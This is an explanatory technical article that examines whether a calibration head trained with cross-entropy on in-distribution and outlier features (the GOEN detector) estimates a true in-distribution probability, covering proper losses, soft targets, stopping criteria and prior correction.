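# Does a calibration head trained on out-of-distribution features estimate the probability that an input is in-distribution?

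## What is a calibration head, and what is claimed for it?

Out-of-distribution detection is the machine learning task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution of a model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers. The task exists because a classifier with a fixed list of classes assigns one of them to any input, often with high confidence. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an automated diagnosis system that should flag a disease for which it has no class, because a confident match to a known disease could lead to fatal treatment.

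Authors differ on what counts as OOD. They commonly distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the same classes look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. *COOkeD* (2025) treats such inputs as ID because the classifier should still be able to handle them. The probability theory is the same under either definition, but one still has to choose a definition because it determines which examples are labeled ID and which OOD.

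The usual detector computes one score per input and compares it with a threshold. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) reviews common scores, including the distance from the input to the training data in the network's internal representation, the classifier's largest output, and the disagreement among several networks. According to the paper, a common threshold is the value that 5% of fresh ID examples exceed. The system then abstains on every input whose score exceeds the threshold, including those 5%.

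No single score works best for every kind of outlier. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared eleven existing detectors on the same image data and found that one did best on photographs of house numbers, another on unfamiliar objects, and a third on pure noise. This is a reason to combine several scores, which a calibration head does. It is a small model that takes a few scores (the summary features) and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its developers fit it on labeled examples, some ID and some from a collection of outliers they chose. They then often describe the number as the probability that the input is ID.

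### The probability in question

Write $m$ for the summary features of an input, and $t$ for its label: $t = 1$ for an ID example and $t = 0$ for an outlier. Let $p(m)$ be the density of the features among ID examples and $q(m)$ their density among outliers. Now mix the two kinds of example, with a share $\pi$ of ID examples. This share is the prior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that an example from the mixture is ID once its features are known:

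$$\eta(m) = P(t = 1 \mid m) = \frac{\pi\, p(m)}{\pi\, p(m) + (1-\pi)\, q(m)}.$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues write the same formula for the whole image instead of a few features. As a toy example, suppose that the only feature is the distance to the training data, sorted into three bands, and that half of the mixture is ID.

| Distance | Share of ID examples | Share of outliers | $\eta$ when $\pi = 1/2$ |
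|---|---|---|---|
| near | 70% | 10% | 0.875 |
| middle | 25% | 30% | 0.455 |
| far | 5% | 60% | 0.077 |

For the near band, the posterior is 0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.875. A head that matched this mixture's posterior exactly would return 0.875 for every near input.

The column for outliers required a choice, because "any other distribution" does not specify a single distribution. $q$ has no value until someone states which outliers are in the mixture and in what proportions, so $\eta$ is always defined for a particular mixture. The two mixtures that matter for a calibration head are the training mixture, on which its developers fit it, and the deployment mixture, on which it is used.

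### Why a ranking may not be enough

Researchers mostly judge detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID example gets a more ID-like score than a random outlier, with ties counting as one half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the toy case, AUROC is about 0.87.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Replacing every $\eta$ with its square root therefore changes no AUROC.

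Decisions can change, though. Suppose a hospital's software reads scans. Reading an ID scan automatically costs nothing, reading an outlier automatically costs 100 units on average (a wrong diagnosis that nobody catches), and passing any scan to a doctor costs 5 units. For a scan with posterior $\eta$, automatic reading has an expected cost of $100(1 - \eta)$, which is below 5 only when $\eta$ is above 0.95. A scan with $\eta = 0.91$ should go to the doctor, because reading it automatically would cost 9 units on average. A detector that reports $\sqrt{\eta}$ gives this scan 0.954, so the software reads it automatically, and the expected cost is 4 units higher than necessary.

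The hospital could still use the distorted score by tuning a new cutoff on labelled scans, including outliers from its own wards, but it would have to retune whenever the costs changed. With a correct posterior for its own mixture, it could calculate the cutoff from the costs alone.

A detector is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives the value $v$, a fraction $v$ are ID. This property lies between merely ranking inputs and matching the full posterior $\eta$. "Calibration" more often refers to a classifier's confidence in its chosen class, meaning that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. The calibration error that Ray reports is of this ordinary kind and concerns the classes of ID images. The detection results in the same tables are AUROCs, which measure how well the head ranks inputs but don't measure the accuracy of its probabilities.

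### Earlier heads

The device is older than deep learning's interest in outliers. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, started from the support vector machine, a classifier that returns an unbounded score $f$ and uses only its sign to choose between two classes. Platt argued that a classifier should output a calibrated posterior probability so that later processing can use it. He left the trained classifier as it was and fitted a sigmoid curve on top:

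$$P(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp(Af + B)}.$$

Only $A$ and $B$ are fitted. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, write out the loss that Platt minimised. It is binary cross-entropy (BCE), the same loss that today's heads use, with targets slightly inside 0 and 1. With 1,000 positive examples, for instance, the positive target is 0.999. They also prove that the problem is convex, so a suitable algorithm reaches the best $A$ and $B$ from any starting point. Platt's own pseudo-code did not guarantee this.

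In Platt's setting, both classes belong to the task, and the training data contain examples of each. For an OOD detector, developers assemble a stand-in for the negative class, and using this stand-in causes most of the later problems.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) described a detector that ends in a logistic regression. The detector measured an image's distance from the nearest class of training data at several depths of a network, and the regression weighted and summed these distances. For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues fitted the regression on a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers, with the outliers taken from the same dataset as those in the test. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), with house numbers as the outliers,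 the distance at the last layer alone caught 54.5% of outliers at a threshold that kept 95% of ID images, while the weighted sum caught 91.5%.

Lee and colleagues called the output a confidence score and did not present it as a probability of being ID. *Unity is strength* (2021) combines layer-wise scores in the same way to catch adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier), and describes the logistic regression as modelling their "posterior probability". Ray states the probabilistic reading as a theorem.

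### GOEN, step by step

Ray's system, GOEN (Geometry-Optimised Epistemic Network), is built on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. Ray trains the network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and sets aside 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. For each image, he takes 128 numbers from an early stage of the network, which carry mostly texture and colour, and 512 from the last stage, which carry more information about what the object is. Another layer compresses these 640 numbers to a vector $z$ of 512, and the classifier predicts the class from $z$.

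Ray then freezes the network. He rescales every $z$ to length one (the rescaled vector is $\tilde z$), averages the training vectors of each class to get ten class means $\mu_c$, and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the vectors spread around their class means. He uses these quantities and the class probabilities to compute three features for any image.

- **Log-Mahalanobis distance**, $m_1 = \log(\min_c d_c + 1)$, where $d_c = (\tilde z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\tilde z - \mu_c)$. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a class mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a step of length 1 along the first axis adds 0.25 to $d_c$, and the same step along the second adds 4. Ray takes the nearest class, and the logarithm tames very large values. A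 high $m_1$ suggests an outlier.

- **Largest cosine similarity to a class mean**, $m_2 = \max_c \tilde z^\top \mu_c$. This feature measures how closely the image's vector points in the direction of some class, and it ignores the spread of the data. (An average of unit vectors is shorter than one unless they all coincide, so the printed formula really gives the cosine multiplied by the length of the class mean.) A high $m_2$ suggests an ID image.

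- **Predictive entropy**, $m_3 = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. It is 0 when all the probability sits on one class and about 2.30 when the ten classes share it equally. With 90% on one class and the rest spread evenly, it is about 0.54. A high $m_3$ means an undecided classifier, which is weak evidence for an outlier, since a blurred cat can have the same effect.

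All three features come from a network trained only to tell ten classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that trying to detect new classes from the features or outputs of a supervised classifier is often not a sensible objective. If this is a problem, it also affects a calibration head, because the head's only inputs are $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$.

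The head is a multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and a sigmoid that keeps the output between 0 and 1. It has 2,369 adjustable parameters, compared with the two in Platt scaling. Ray's paper is inconsistent on some details. The formula for the head shows one hidden layer where the text describes two, and the architecture diagram omits the compression from 640 numbers to 512.

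For the head's training data Ray combines three sources:

- the 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, which he had already used to decide when to stop training the classifier;
- 5,000 images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View;
- 2,000 images of random noise.

The other 21,032 images in SVHN's test set are held out for evaluation. Regardless of these totals, each training batch is half ID images and half outliers, so the training mixture has $\pi = 1/2$. The outliers are half SVHN and half noise. Ray minimises BCE with targets of 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1, and uses the gap between the two groups' average scores to decide when to stop. The AUROC is 0.937 on the held-out SVHN images, 0.908 on images from fifty classes of CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset not used to fit the head), and 1.000 on noise.

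### What Theorem 3 claims

The theorem, which is in an appendix, uses $t = 1$ for ID, so its ideal output is the probability of being ID. In GOEN as Ray trains it, ID images have the low target, so a high output means OOD. The paper's survey of related work nevertheless describes the output as a calibrated probability of being ID. The mismatch doesn't affect the mathematics, because BCE treats the two labels symmetrically and swapping them turns an output $u$ into $1 - u$. But it could mislead a user into reading 0.95 as near-certainty that an input is familiar. From here on, $u$ is the predicted probability of being ID, and GOEN's output corresponds to $1 - u$.

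Ray's statement contains three claims, and each could fail while the others held.

**The ideal output is a conditional expectation.** Consider every measurable function from the three features to the interval from 0 to 1, which in practice means any function one could write down. Under the loss $\ell(u, t) = -t \log u - (1 - t) \log(1 - u)$, Ray claims, the function with the lowest expected loss is

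$$u^*(m) = \mathbb{E}[t \mid m].$$

Because $t$ is always 0 or 1, its average among inputs with features $m$ is the share that are ID, so $u^*$ is the posterior $\eta$. Which property of this loss makes the minimiser a probability, and does the result still hold with targets of 0.05 and 0.95?

**The fitted head converges to that ideal.** Ray assumes that the training pairs $(m_i, t_i)$ are drawn independently from one joint distribution. He claims that the empirical risk minimiser, the function with the lowest average loss on the sample, then approaches $u^*$ as the sample grows, "under standard regularity conditions", which he does not list. The theorem refers to all measurable functions and its proof to a "sufficiently rich function class", but GOEN uses one network of fixed size and stops training early. Under which conditions would the convergence hold, and does this network meet them?

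Ray concludes that "the calibration head learns the true posterior probability that a sample is ID". This statement doesn't specify the mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which the posterior depends on, or what the probability is conditional on. Ray first defines $\eta$ as a function of the 512 numbers in $\tilde z$, but the proof uses the three in $m$. This leaves open which posterior the head approximates, and whether that posterior is still the right one for an input that is neither a house number nor noise.

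## Why does minimising cross-entropy recover a conditional probability?

Ray proves in a few lines of calculus that the ideal output is the posterior, and the proof is correct for the loss he writes down. The same calculation shows how wrong a head can be when its loss is slightly above the minimum, and how the result changes when the targets are 0.05 and 0.95.

Suppose that 100 inputs in the mixture have the same features $m$, and that 80 of them are ID. The head's only input is $m$, so it outputs the same number $u$ for all 100. Each ID example adds $-\log u$ to the loss and each outlier adds $-\log(1-u)$ (logarithms are natural here and below), for a total of $-80\log u - 20\log(1-u)$. This total is the negative logarithm of $u^{80}(1-u)^{20}$, the probability of getting these labels if each input were ID with probability $u$. Minimising BCE is therefore maximum likelihood estimation,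 and the labels are most likely when $u = 0.8$.

For a general posterior $\eta$, the expected loss at one value of $m$ and its slope in $u$ are

$$L(\eta,u) = -\eta\log u-(1-\eta)\log(1-u), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -\frac{\eta}{u}+\frac{1-\eta}{1-u} = \frac{u-\eta}{u(1-u)}.$$

The slope is negative when $u < \eta$ and positive when $u > \eta$, so the loss has a single minimum, at $u = \eta$. If $\eta$ is exactly 0 or 1, the minimum is at an endpoint of the interval, which a sigmoid can approach but never reach.

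This gives the best prediction at a single value of $m$. The expected loss over the mixture is the average of $L(\eta(m), u(m))$ over all $m$. Ray allows every measurable function, so the choice of $u$ at one $m$ doesn't restrict the choice at any other, and the function with the lowest expected loss takes the best value at each $m$. In the toy example with three distance bands, it returns 0.875, 0.455 and 0.077. A head that had to give the near and middle bands the same value would do best with 0.704, the share of ID examples in the two bands together, which is too low for the near band and too high for the middle one.

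The expected loss averages only over values of $m$ that occur in the mixture. The head's output at other values doesn't affect the loss, so a minimiser can return anything there. For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues, who state the same minimiser for a network that takes the whole image as input, recommend training outliers that cover the entire input space.

### From excess loss to error

Even a perfect head has a positive loss unless the features separate ID examples from outliers completely. At $\eta = 0.8$, the correct output of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.500. An output of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.592, which is 0.092 above the minimum.

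Subtracting $L(\eta,\eta)$ from $L(\eta,u)$ gives this excess in general:

$$L(\eta,u)-L(\eta,\eta) = \eta\log\frac{\eta}{u}+(1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-u} = \mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,u).$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when $u = \eta$. If $R(u)$ is the expected loss of a head $u$ over the whole mixture, its excess risk is the average divergence, $R(u)-R(\eta) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\eta(m)\,\|\,u(m))]$.

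Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into an ordinary distance: $\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,u) \ge 2(\eta-u)^2$. In the example, 0.092 is indeed more than $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$. The inequality follows from the slope above. Since $u(1-u)$ is never more than 1/4, the slope is always at least four times as steep as the distance $u - \eta$, and adding it up on the way from $\eta$ to $u$ gives at least $2(u-\eta)^2$. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, express the same fact by calling BCE "4-strongly proper". Averaged over the mixture,

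$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-u)^2\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(u)-R(\eta)\big).$$

With an excess risk of 0.01, the root-mean-square error of the head's probabilities is at most 0.071. This bounds only the average error, so errors on rare inputs can be large. For example, a head that is exact on 99% of the mixture and returns 0.035 instead of 0.5 on the remaining 1% also has an excess risk of about 0.01.

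Developers can estimate $R(u)$ on held-out data, but they don't know $R(\eta)$. In the toy example, $R(\eta)$ is 0.428 and a head that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so a measured loss of 0.44 would be close to ideal. If the features separated the two groups almost perfectly, the same loss would indicate a very poor head. Comparing two heads on the same features and mixture is safer, because $R(\eta)$ cancels and the difference in loss equals the difference in excess risk.

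A small excess risk also guarantees a good ranking. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, bounds how far the head's AUROC can fall below the best that the features allow. For BCE and a balanced mixture, the shortfall is at most 2.83 times the square root of the excess risk. This bound is loose, allowing a shortfall of 0.28 at an excess risk of 0.01 and 0.028 at 0.0001, but it goes to zero as the excess risk does. A good ranking does not guarantee a small excess risk, as the $\sqrt{\eta}$ example showed.

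Kotłowski and Dembczyński point out that someone who minimises a loss of this kind doesn't need to know during training how serious each kind of mistake is, because that affects only the later choice of decision threshold, as in the hospital example.

### Other losses with the same minimum

BCE shares its minimiser with a whole family, the strictly proper losses. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a way of scoring forecasts that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. The Brier score is the squared error $(u-t)^2$. Its expected value at one $m$ is

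$$\eta(1-u)^2+(1-\eta)u^2 = (u-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta),$$

so the minimum is again at $u=\eta$, and the excess is exactly the squared error of the probability.

Waghmare and Ziegel also give a theorem that connects this family to calibration heads. A loss is strictly proper exactly when, for every joint distribution of features and labels, the true conditional distribution is the only minimiser of the expected loss. Functions that differ only where the mixture has no examples count as the same. Ray's first claim is this theorem applied to BCE and three particular features, and it doesn't depend on Mahalanobis distances or on what an outlier is.

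Savage found a construction in 1971 that produces every such loss. Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve at posterior $\eta$. For BCE this is the binary entropy, $-\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)$, a dome that starts at 0, peaks at 0.693 for $\eta=1/2$ and returns to 0. Now fix an output $u$ and let $\eta$ vary. The expected loss is then a straight line in $\eta$, since it is $\eta$ times one constant plus $1-\eta$ times another. If the loss is proper, this line touches the dome at $\eta=u$ and never passes below it, so it is a tangent. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, state the result as a formula: a loss is proper if and only if $H$ is concave and

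$$L(\eta,u)=H(u)+(\eta-u)H'(u).$$

Many authors use the convex function $-H$ instead. The excess loss, which is the height of the tangent above the dome at $\eta$, is then the Bregman divergence of $-H$. For BCE, this is the KL divergence. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) gives the representation for any number of labels.

The construction also works in reverse. Agarwal starts from a concave $H$ and sets the loss to $H(u)+(1-u)H'(u)$ for an ID example and $H(u)-uH'(u)$ for an outlier. With $H(u)=u(1-u)$, the ID loss is $(1-u)^2$, the Brier score. With the binary entropy, it is $-\log u$, or BCE. If the graph of $H$ has a straight segment, every output along it shares the same tangent, so the loss is still proper but not strictly proper.

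BCE and Brier therefore agree on the ideal head. They disagree about how bad the others are, especially near 0 and 1. This is the penalty for an outlier that a head declares ID with increasing confidence:

| Output for an outlier | BCE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.810 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 |

The Brier loss can't exceed 1, while the BCE loss has no upper limit. Reid and Williamson explain the difference in terms of decisions. Suppose the system accepts an input as ID when its estimated probability is above a cutoff $c$. The penalty is $c$ for accepting an outlier and $1-c$ for rejecting an ID example. For the hospital, $c=0.95$, because reading an outlier automatically is 95 units worse than sending it to the doctor, and sending an ID scan to the doctor is 5 units worse than reading it automatically. Every proper loss that is zero for a perfect prediction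 is a weighted sum of these penalties over all cutoffs. Brier weights all cutoffs equally. BCE uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is 4 at a cutoff of 0.5, 21 at 0.95 and 101 at 0.99.

This can change which of two imperfect heads scores better. Suppose $\eta=0.99$ for some input, and one head outputs 0.97 and another 0.999. The second head has the better Brier score because its output is closer to $\eta$ (an excess of 0.00008 against 0.0004), but the first has the better BCE (an excess of 0.009 against 0.014). If an unnoticed outlier cost the hospital 1,000 units instead of 100, its cutoff would be 0.995, and the head that outputs 0.999 would make the wrong decision. At the old cutoff of 0.95, both heads decide correctly. BCE is the more sensible choice for someone who expects to use extreme cutoffs, but a few confident mistakes or mislabelled training images can dominate the loss.

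### Losses that recover something else

Many reasonable-looking losses are not minimised by the posterior. The simplest is the absolute error $|t-u|$. Its expected value is $\eta(1-u)+(1-\eta)u = \eta+(1-2\eta)u$, which is linear in $u$, so the minimum is at $u=1$ if $\eta$ is above one half and at $u=0$ if it is below. If $\eta$ is exactly one half, every output is equally good. Reid and Williamson give a test for such losses. Let $\ell_1(u)$ be the loss for an ID example and $\ell_0(u)$ the loss for an outlier. A differentiable loss is proper only if $-\ell_1'(u)/(1-u)$ equals $\ell_0'(u)/u$ for every $u$. For absolute error, these are $1/(1-u)$ and $1/u$, which are equal only at $u=1/2$.

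The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has the same defect. For an unbounded score $f$, the loss is $\max(0,1-f)$ on an ID example and $\max(0,1+f)$ on an outlier. The best score is $+1$ when $\eta$ is above one half and $-1$ when it is below. Inputs with posteriors 0.55 and 0.99 therefore have the same ideal score, and no later transformation of that score can distinguish them. Platt scaling helps in practice because fitted support vector machines return many different scores, but the hinge loss gives no reason to expect those scores to be a function of the posterior.

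Focal loss is a milder case. It multiplies the BCE penalty by a power of $1-v$, where $v$ is the probability the head gave the correct label, so easy examples count for less. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that its minimiser is on the same side of one half as the posterior but generally doesn't equal it, and can be either underconfident or overconfident. With an exponent of 2, the output that minimises the expected loss for $\eta=0.8$ is about 0.63.

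| Loss | Ideal output at $\eta=0.6$ | at $\eta=0.8$ | at $\eta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCE or Brier | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Focal, exponent 2 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge (score $f$) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In the focal row, the ideal output still increases with $\eta$, so one can undo the distortion. For example, an ideal output of 0.75 always corresponds to a posterior of 0.95. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* derives the transformation and finds that it improves the probability estimates in experiments. For absolute error and hinge, the ideal output shows only whether the posterior is above or below one half, so no transformation can recover its exact value.

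### What GOEN's soft targets do

Ray's proof assumes labels of 0 and 1, but his training procedure uses a target of 0.05 for ID images and 0.95 for outliers. Write $s$ for GOEN's output, where high means OOD. BCE is linear in the target, so the loss for an ID image is

$$-0.05\log s-0.95\log(1-s).$$

This is the average loss one would get by calling the image an outlier 5% of the time. For an outlier, the two weights swap. Training with these soft targets therefore has the same expected loss as training on hard labels of which a random 5% are wrong, and the minimiser is the probability of the label "outlier" after this corruption:

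$$s^*(m)=0.05\,\eta(m)+0.95\,(1-\eta(m))=0.95-0.9\,\eta(m).$$

So the ideal GOEN head's output $s$ is the posterior $\eta$ after a rescaling and a shift. Inverting these gives $\eta=(0.95-s)/0.9$.

| Posterior $\eta$ | Ideal GOEN output $s$ | $1-s$, read naively as $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 0.8 | 0.230 | 0.770 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.770 | 0.230 |
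| 0 | 0.950 | 0.050 |

The distortion is at most 0.05 and doesn't change AUROC, but it can still lead to bad decisions. If the hospital's software used $1-s$ as the posterior, an ideal head's value would never exceed the cutoff of 0.95, and every scan would go to a doctor. The correct cutoff for $1-s$ is 0.905.

The guarantee from Pinsker's inequality still holds after the correction, with a slightly worse constant. Let $\hat\eta=(0.95-s)/0.9$ be the corrected output. The excess risk under soft targets is at least $2(s^*-s)^2$ on average, which equals $1.62(\eta-\hat\eta)^2$. A real network can also produce values that don't correspond to any posterior. For example, an output of $s=0.02$ corrects to 1.03, which a user would have to clip to 1.

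Energy-based OOD detection fine-tunes a classifier so that its energy, a score calculated from its raw outputs, is close to a low target for ID images and a higher target for training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal energy also depends on the posterior, changing linearly from one target to the other. For example, if the targets are −20 for ID and −10 for outliers, a posterior of 0.8 corresponds to an energy of −18. Users are less likely to mistake this score for a probability, because probabilities can't be negative.

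Soft targets are useful when the features separate the two classes perfectly, as GOEN's do for noise images and CIFAR-10. With hard targets, the loss on these examples keeps falling as the outputs move towards 0 and 1. Targets of 0.05 and 0.95 put the minimum loss at outputs the network can reach with finite logits.

Platt had a similar concern, but his targets depend on the number of examples. The target is $(N_++1)/(N_++2)$ for positive examples, where $N_+$ is their number, and $1/(N_-+2)$ for negative examples. With 10 positive examples the positive target is 0.917, and with 5,000 it is 0.9998. For GOEN's 5,000 ID images and 7,000 outliers, Platt's formula would move an ideal output of 0.8 by less than 0.001. This distortion vanishes as the sample grows. GOEN's targets don't depend on the sample size, so a larger training set only brings its head closer to $0.95-0.9\,\eta$.

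### What GOEN's stopping rule rewards

Ray trains the head for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data). On held-out images, he tracks the gap in average output that tells him when to stop:

$$G(s)=\mathbb{E}[s\mid \text{outlier}]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid \text{ID}]=\int s(m)\,\big(q(m)-p(m)\big)\,dm.$$

A large gap isn't necessarily good. Because $G$ is linear in $s$, it is maximised by outputting 1 wherever outliers are denser than ID examples and 0 wherever they are less dense. In a balanced mixture, this all-or-nothing rule also minimises the average absolute error of $s$, which is exactly $(1-G)/2$. Choosing the epoch with the largest gap therefore means choosing the one with the smallest absolute error.

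The outputs for the near, middle and far distance bands show how far this criterion can depart from BCE. The cross-entropy in the last column uses the true labels.

| Head | Outputs $s$ | Gap | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of being an outlier | 0.125, 0.545, 0.923 | 0.460 | 0.87 | 0.428 |
| Ideal head under GOEN's targets | 0.163, 0.541, 0.881 | 0.414 | 0.87 | 0.434 |
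| Nearly all-or-nothing | 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.588 | 0.80 | 0.929 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The nearly all-or-nothing head has the largest gap of the four. Its AUROC is worse than that of the true probabilities because it does not distinguish the middle band from the far one, and its cross-entropy is worse than if it ignored its input. The ideal head under GOEN's targets has a smaller gap than the true probabilities, so the stopping rule and the training loss rank the two differently.

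The harm to GOEN may be small, because each training step still reduces the cross-entropy and the stopping rule chooses among at most 20 versions of the head that this training produced. But the rule favours the version with the most extreme outputs, even if they have overshot $0.95-0.9\,\eta$. Ray doesn't report the head's held-out cross-entropy, so the size of the effect is unknown. Stopping at the lowest held-out cross-entropy, with the same soft targets as in training, would remove the conflict without extra computation.

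## How does the mix of training examples enter the output?

A head that minimises BCE perfectly returns the posterior of its training mixture, and its developers choose that mixture. Their choice is easiest to trace in odds. The odds of being ID are $\eta/(1-\eta)$, so a posterior of 0.875 means odds of 7 to 1. Dividing the posterior by its complement cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\eta(m)}{1-\eta(m)}=\frac{p(m)}{q(m)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

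The logarithm of the odds is the logit, which is the number a network computes just before its final sigmoid. It splits into a sum:

$$\operatorname{logit}\eta(m)=\log\frac{p(m)}{q(m)}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first term depends on the input's features through the density ratio $p/q$. The second term is the same for every input and depends only on how often the developers draw an ID example. In the toy example, $p/q$ is 7 for the near band, 0.83 for the middle band and 0.083 for the far band. With a balanced mixture, the second term is zero, so these ratios are the odds.

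GOEN's prior is 1/2 because its training batches are balanced, regardless of how often outliers occur in use. If Ray had drawn uniformly from his 5,000 ID images and 7,000 outliers, the prior would have been 0.42.

The even split of the outliers between SVHN and noise also affects the output, through $q$. GOEN separates noise from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, so noise adds almost nothing to $q$ where the ID images lie, and $q$ there is about half of SVHN's density. This makes $p/q$ about twice what it would be with SVHN as the only outliers. For feature values that are equally common in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the ideal posterior rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Replacing half of the hard outliers with easy ones therefore makes the ideal head assign the same hard input a higher probability of being ID.

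AUROC can't be used to detect an unsuitable prior, because it depends only on how inputs are ranked. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal discriminator ranks inputs identically for every ratio of outliers to in-distribution examples, as long as the two densities stay the same.

### Correcting for a known rate of outliers

Suppose that 99% of the inputs in use are ID, and that $p$ and $q$ are the same as in training. Only the constant in the logit changes. With a deployment prior $\pi'$, the new posterior $\eta'$ satisfies

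$$\operatorname{logit}\eta'=\operatorname{logit}\eta+\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

After balanced training, this correction multiplies the odds by 99. An ID probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 11 to 1, or a probability of about 0.92.

That is a big jump, but counting gives the same answer. Take 10,000 inputs, 9,900 of them ID, and some feature values that occur in 1% of ID inputs and 9% of outliers. They turn up in 99 ID inputs and 9 outliers, so 92% of the inputs with these values are ID. For the three distance bands, the posteriors are:

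| Distance | $\eta$ at 50% ID | at 90% ID | at 99% ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| middle | 0.455 | 0.882 | 0.988 |
| far | 0.077 | 0.429 | 0.892 |

The hospital's software reads a scan automatically when the posterior is above 0.95. Suppose 99% of scans are ID. If the software uses the first column, no scan qualifies, so a doctor reads every scan at a cost of 5 units each. If it uses the last column, only the far band, 5.6% of scans, goes to the doctor. The average cost falls to 0.68 units per scan, including the cost of outliers that the software reads by mistake. The hospital could get the same decisions by keeping the first column and lowering the cutoff to 0.16.

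Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the correction as a formula for the probabilities themselves. In the notation used here, it is

$$\eta'=\frac{\pi'(1-\pi)\,\eta}{\pi'(1-\pi)\,\eta+(1-\pi')\,\pi\,(1-\eta)}.$$

Elkan assumes that the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. His proof needs only the ratio of the two densities at the input, which the old posterior already determines. He considers a balanced training set reasonable when nobody knows the base rate yet, since a user can correct the probabilities later. By this argument Ray's prior of 1/2 is a sensible default, but GOEN's published inference procedure has no correction step after the head's output.

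Elkan also points out that his theorem concerns true probabilities. When the correction is applied to estimates, it can magnify errors. For a head trained on a balanced mix, if 99% of inputs are ID, the correction changes an output of 0.01 to 0.50 and an output of 0.02 to 0.67, so a difference of one percentage point grows to 17.

GOEN's soft targets cause a larger error of this kind. When an input is certainly an outlier, an ideal GOEN head gives $1-s=0.05$. If a user then adjusts this value for a setting where 99% of inputs are ID, the result is 0.84. If the user undoes the soft targets before changing the prior, the posterior stays at 0.

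### The same problem in case-control studies

The same problem arises in epidemiology, in case-control studies, where researchers recruit people who have a disease (cases) and people who don't (controls) and compare their characteristics and past exposures. If one person in 1,000 has the disease and the study has equal numbers of cases and controls, the prior probability of disease is 1/2 in the study but 0.001 in the population.

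The usual model is logistic regression, in which the log odds of disease are $\alpha+\beta^\top z$ for explanatory variables $z$. By the decomposition above, equal sampling adds $\log 999\approx 6.9$ to the intercept $\alpha$ and leaves the slopes $\beta$ unchanged. A study can therefore estimate how much smoking multiplies the odds of a disease without including the disease at its natural rate.

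Ordinary regression software gives valid slopes here, even though it treats disease status as the random outcome and the researchers fixed the number of cases in advance. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000), in *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling*, credit Anderson with discovering in 1972 that one can ignore this difference when the explanatory variables are discrete. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, removed that restriction and showed that the usual standard errors for the slopes remain valid in large samples. Breslow and his co-authors prove that the standard estimator of the slopes is also efficient, meaning that no other regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. But case-control data alone can't identify the intercept, because they contain no information about how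 common the disease is.

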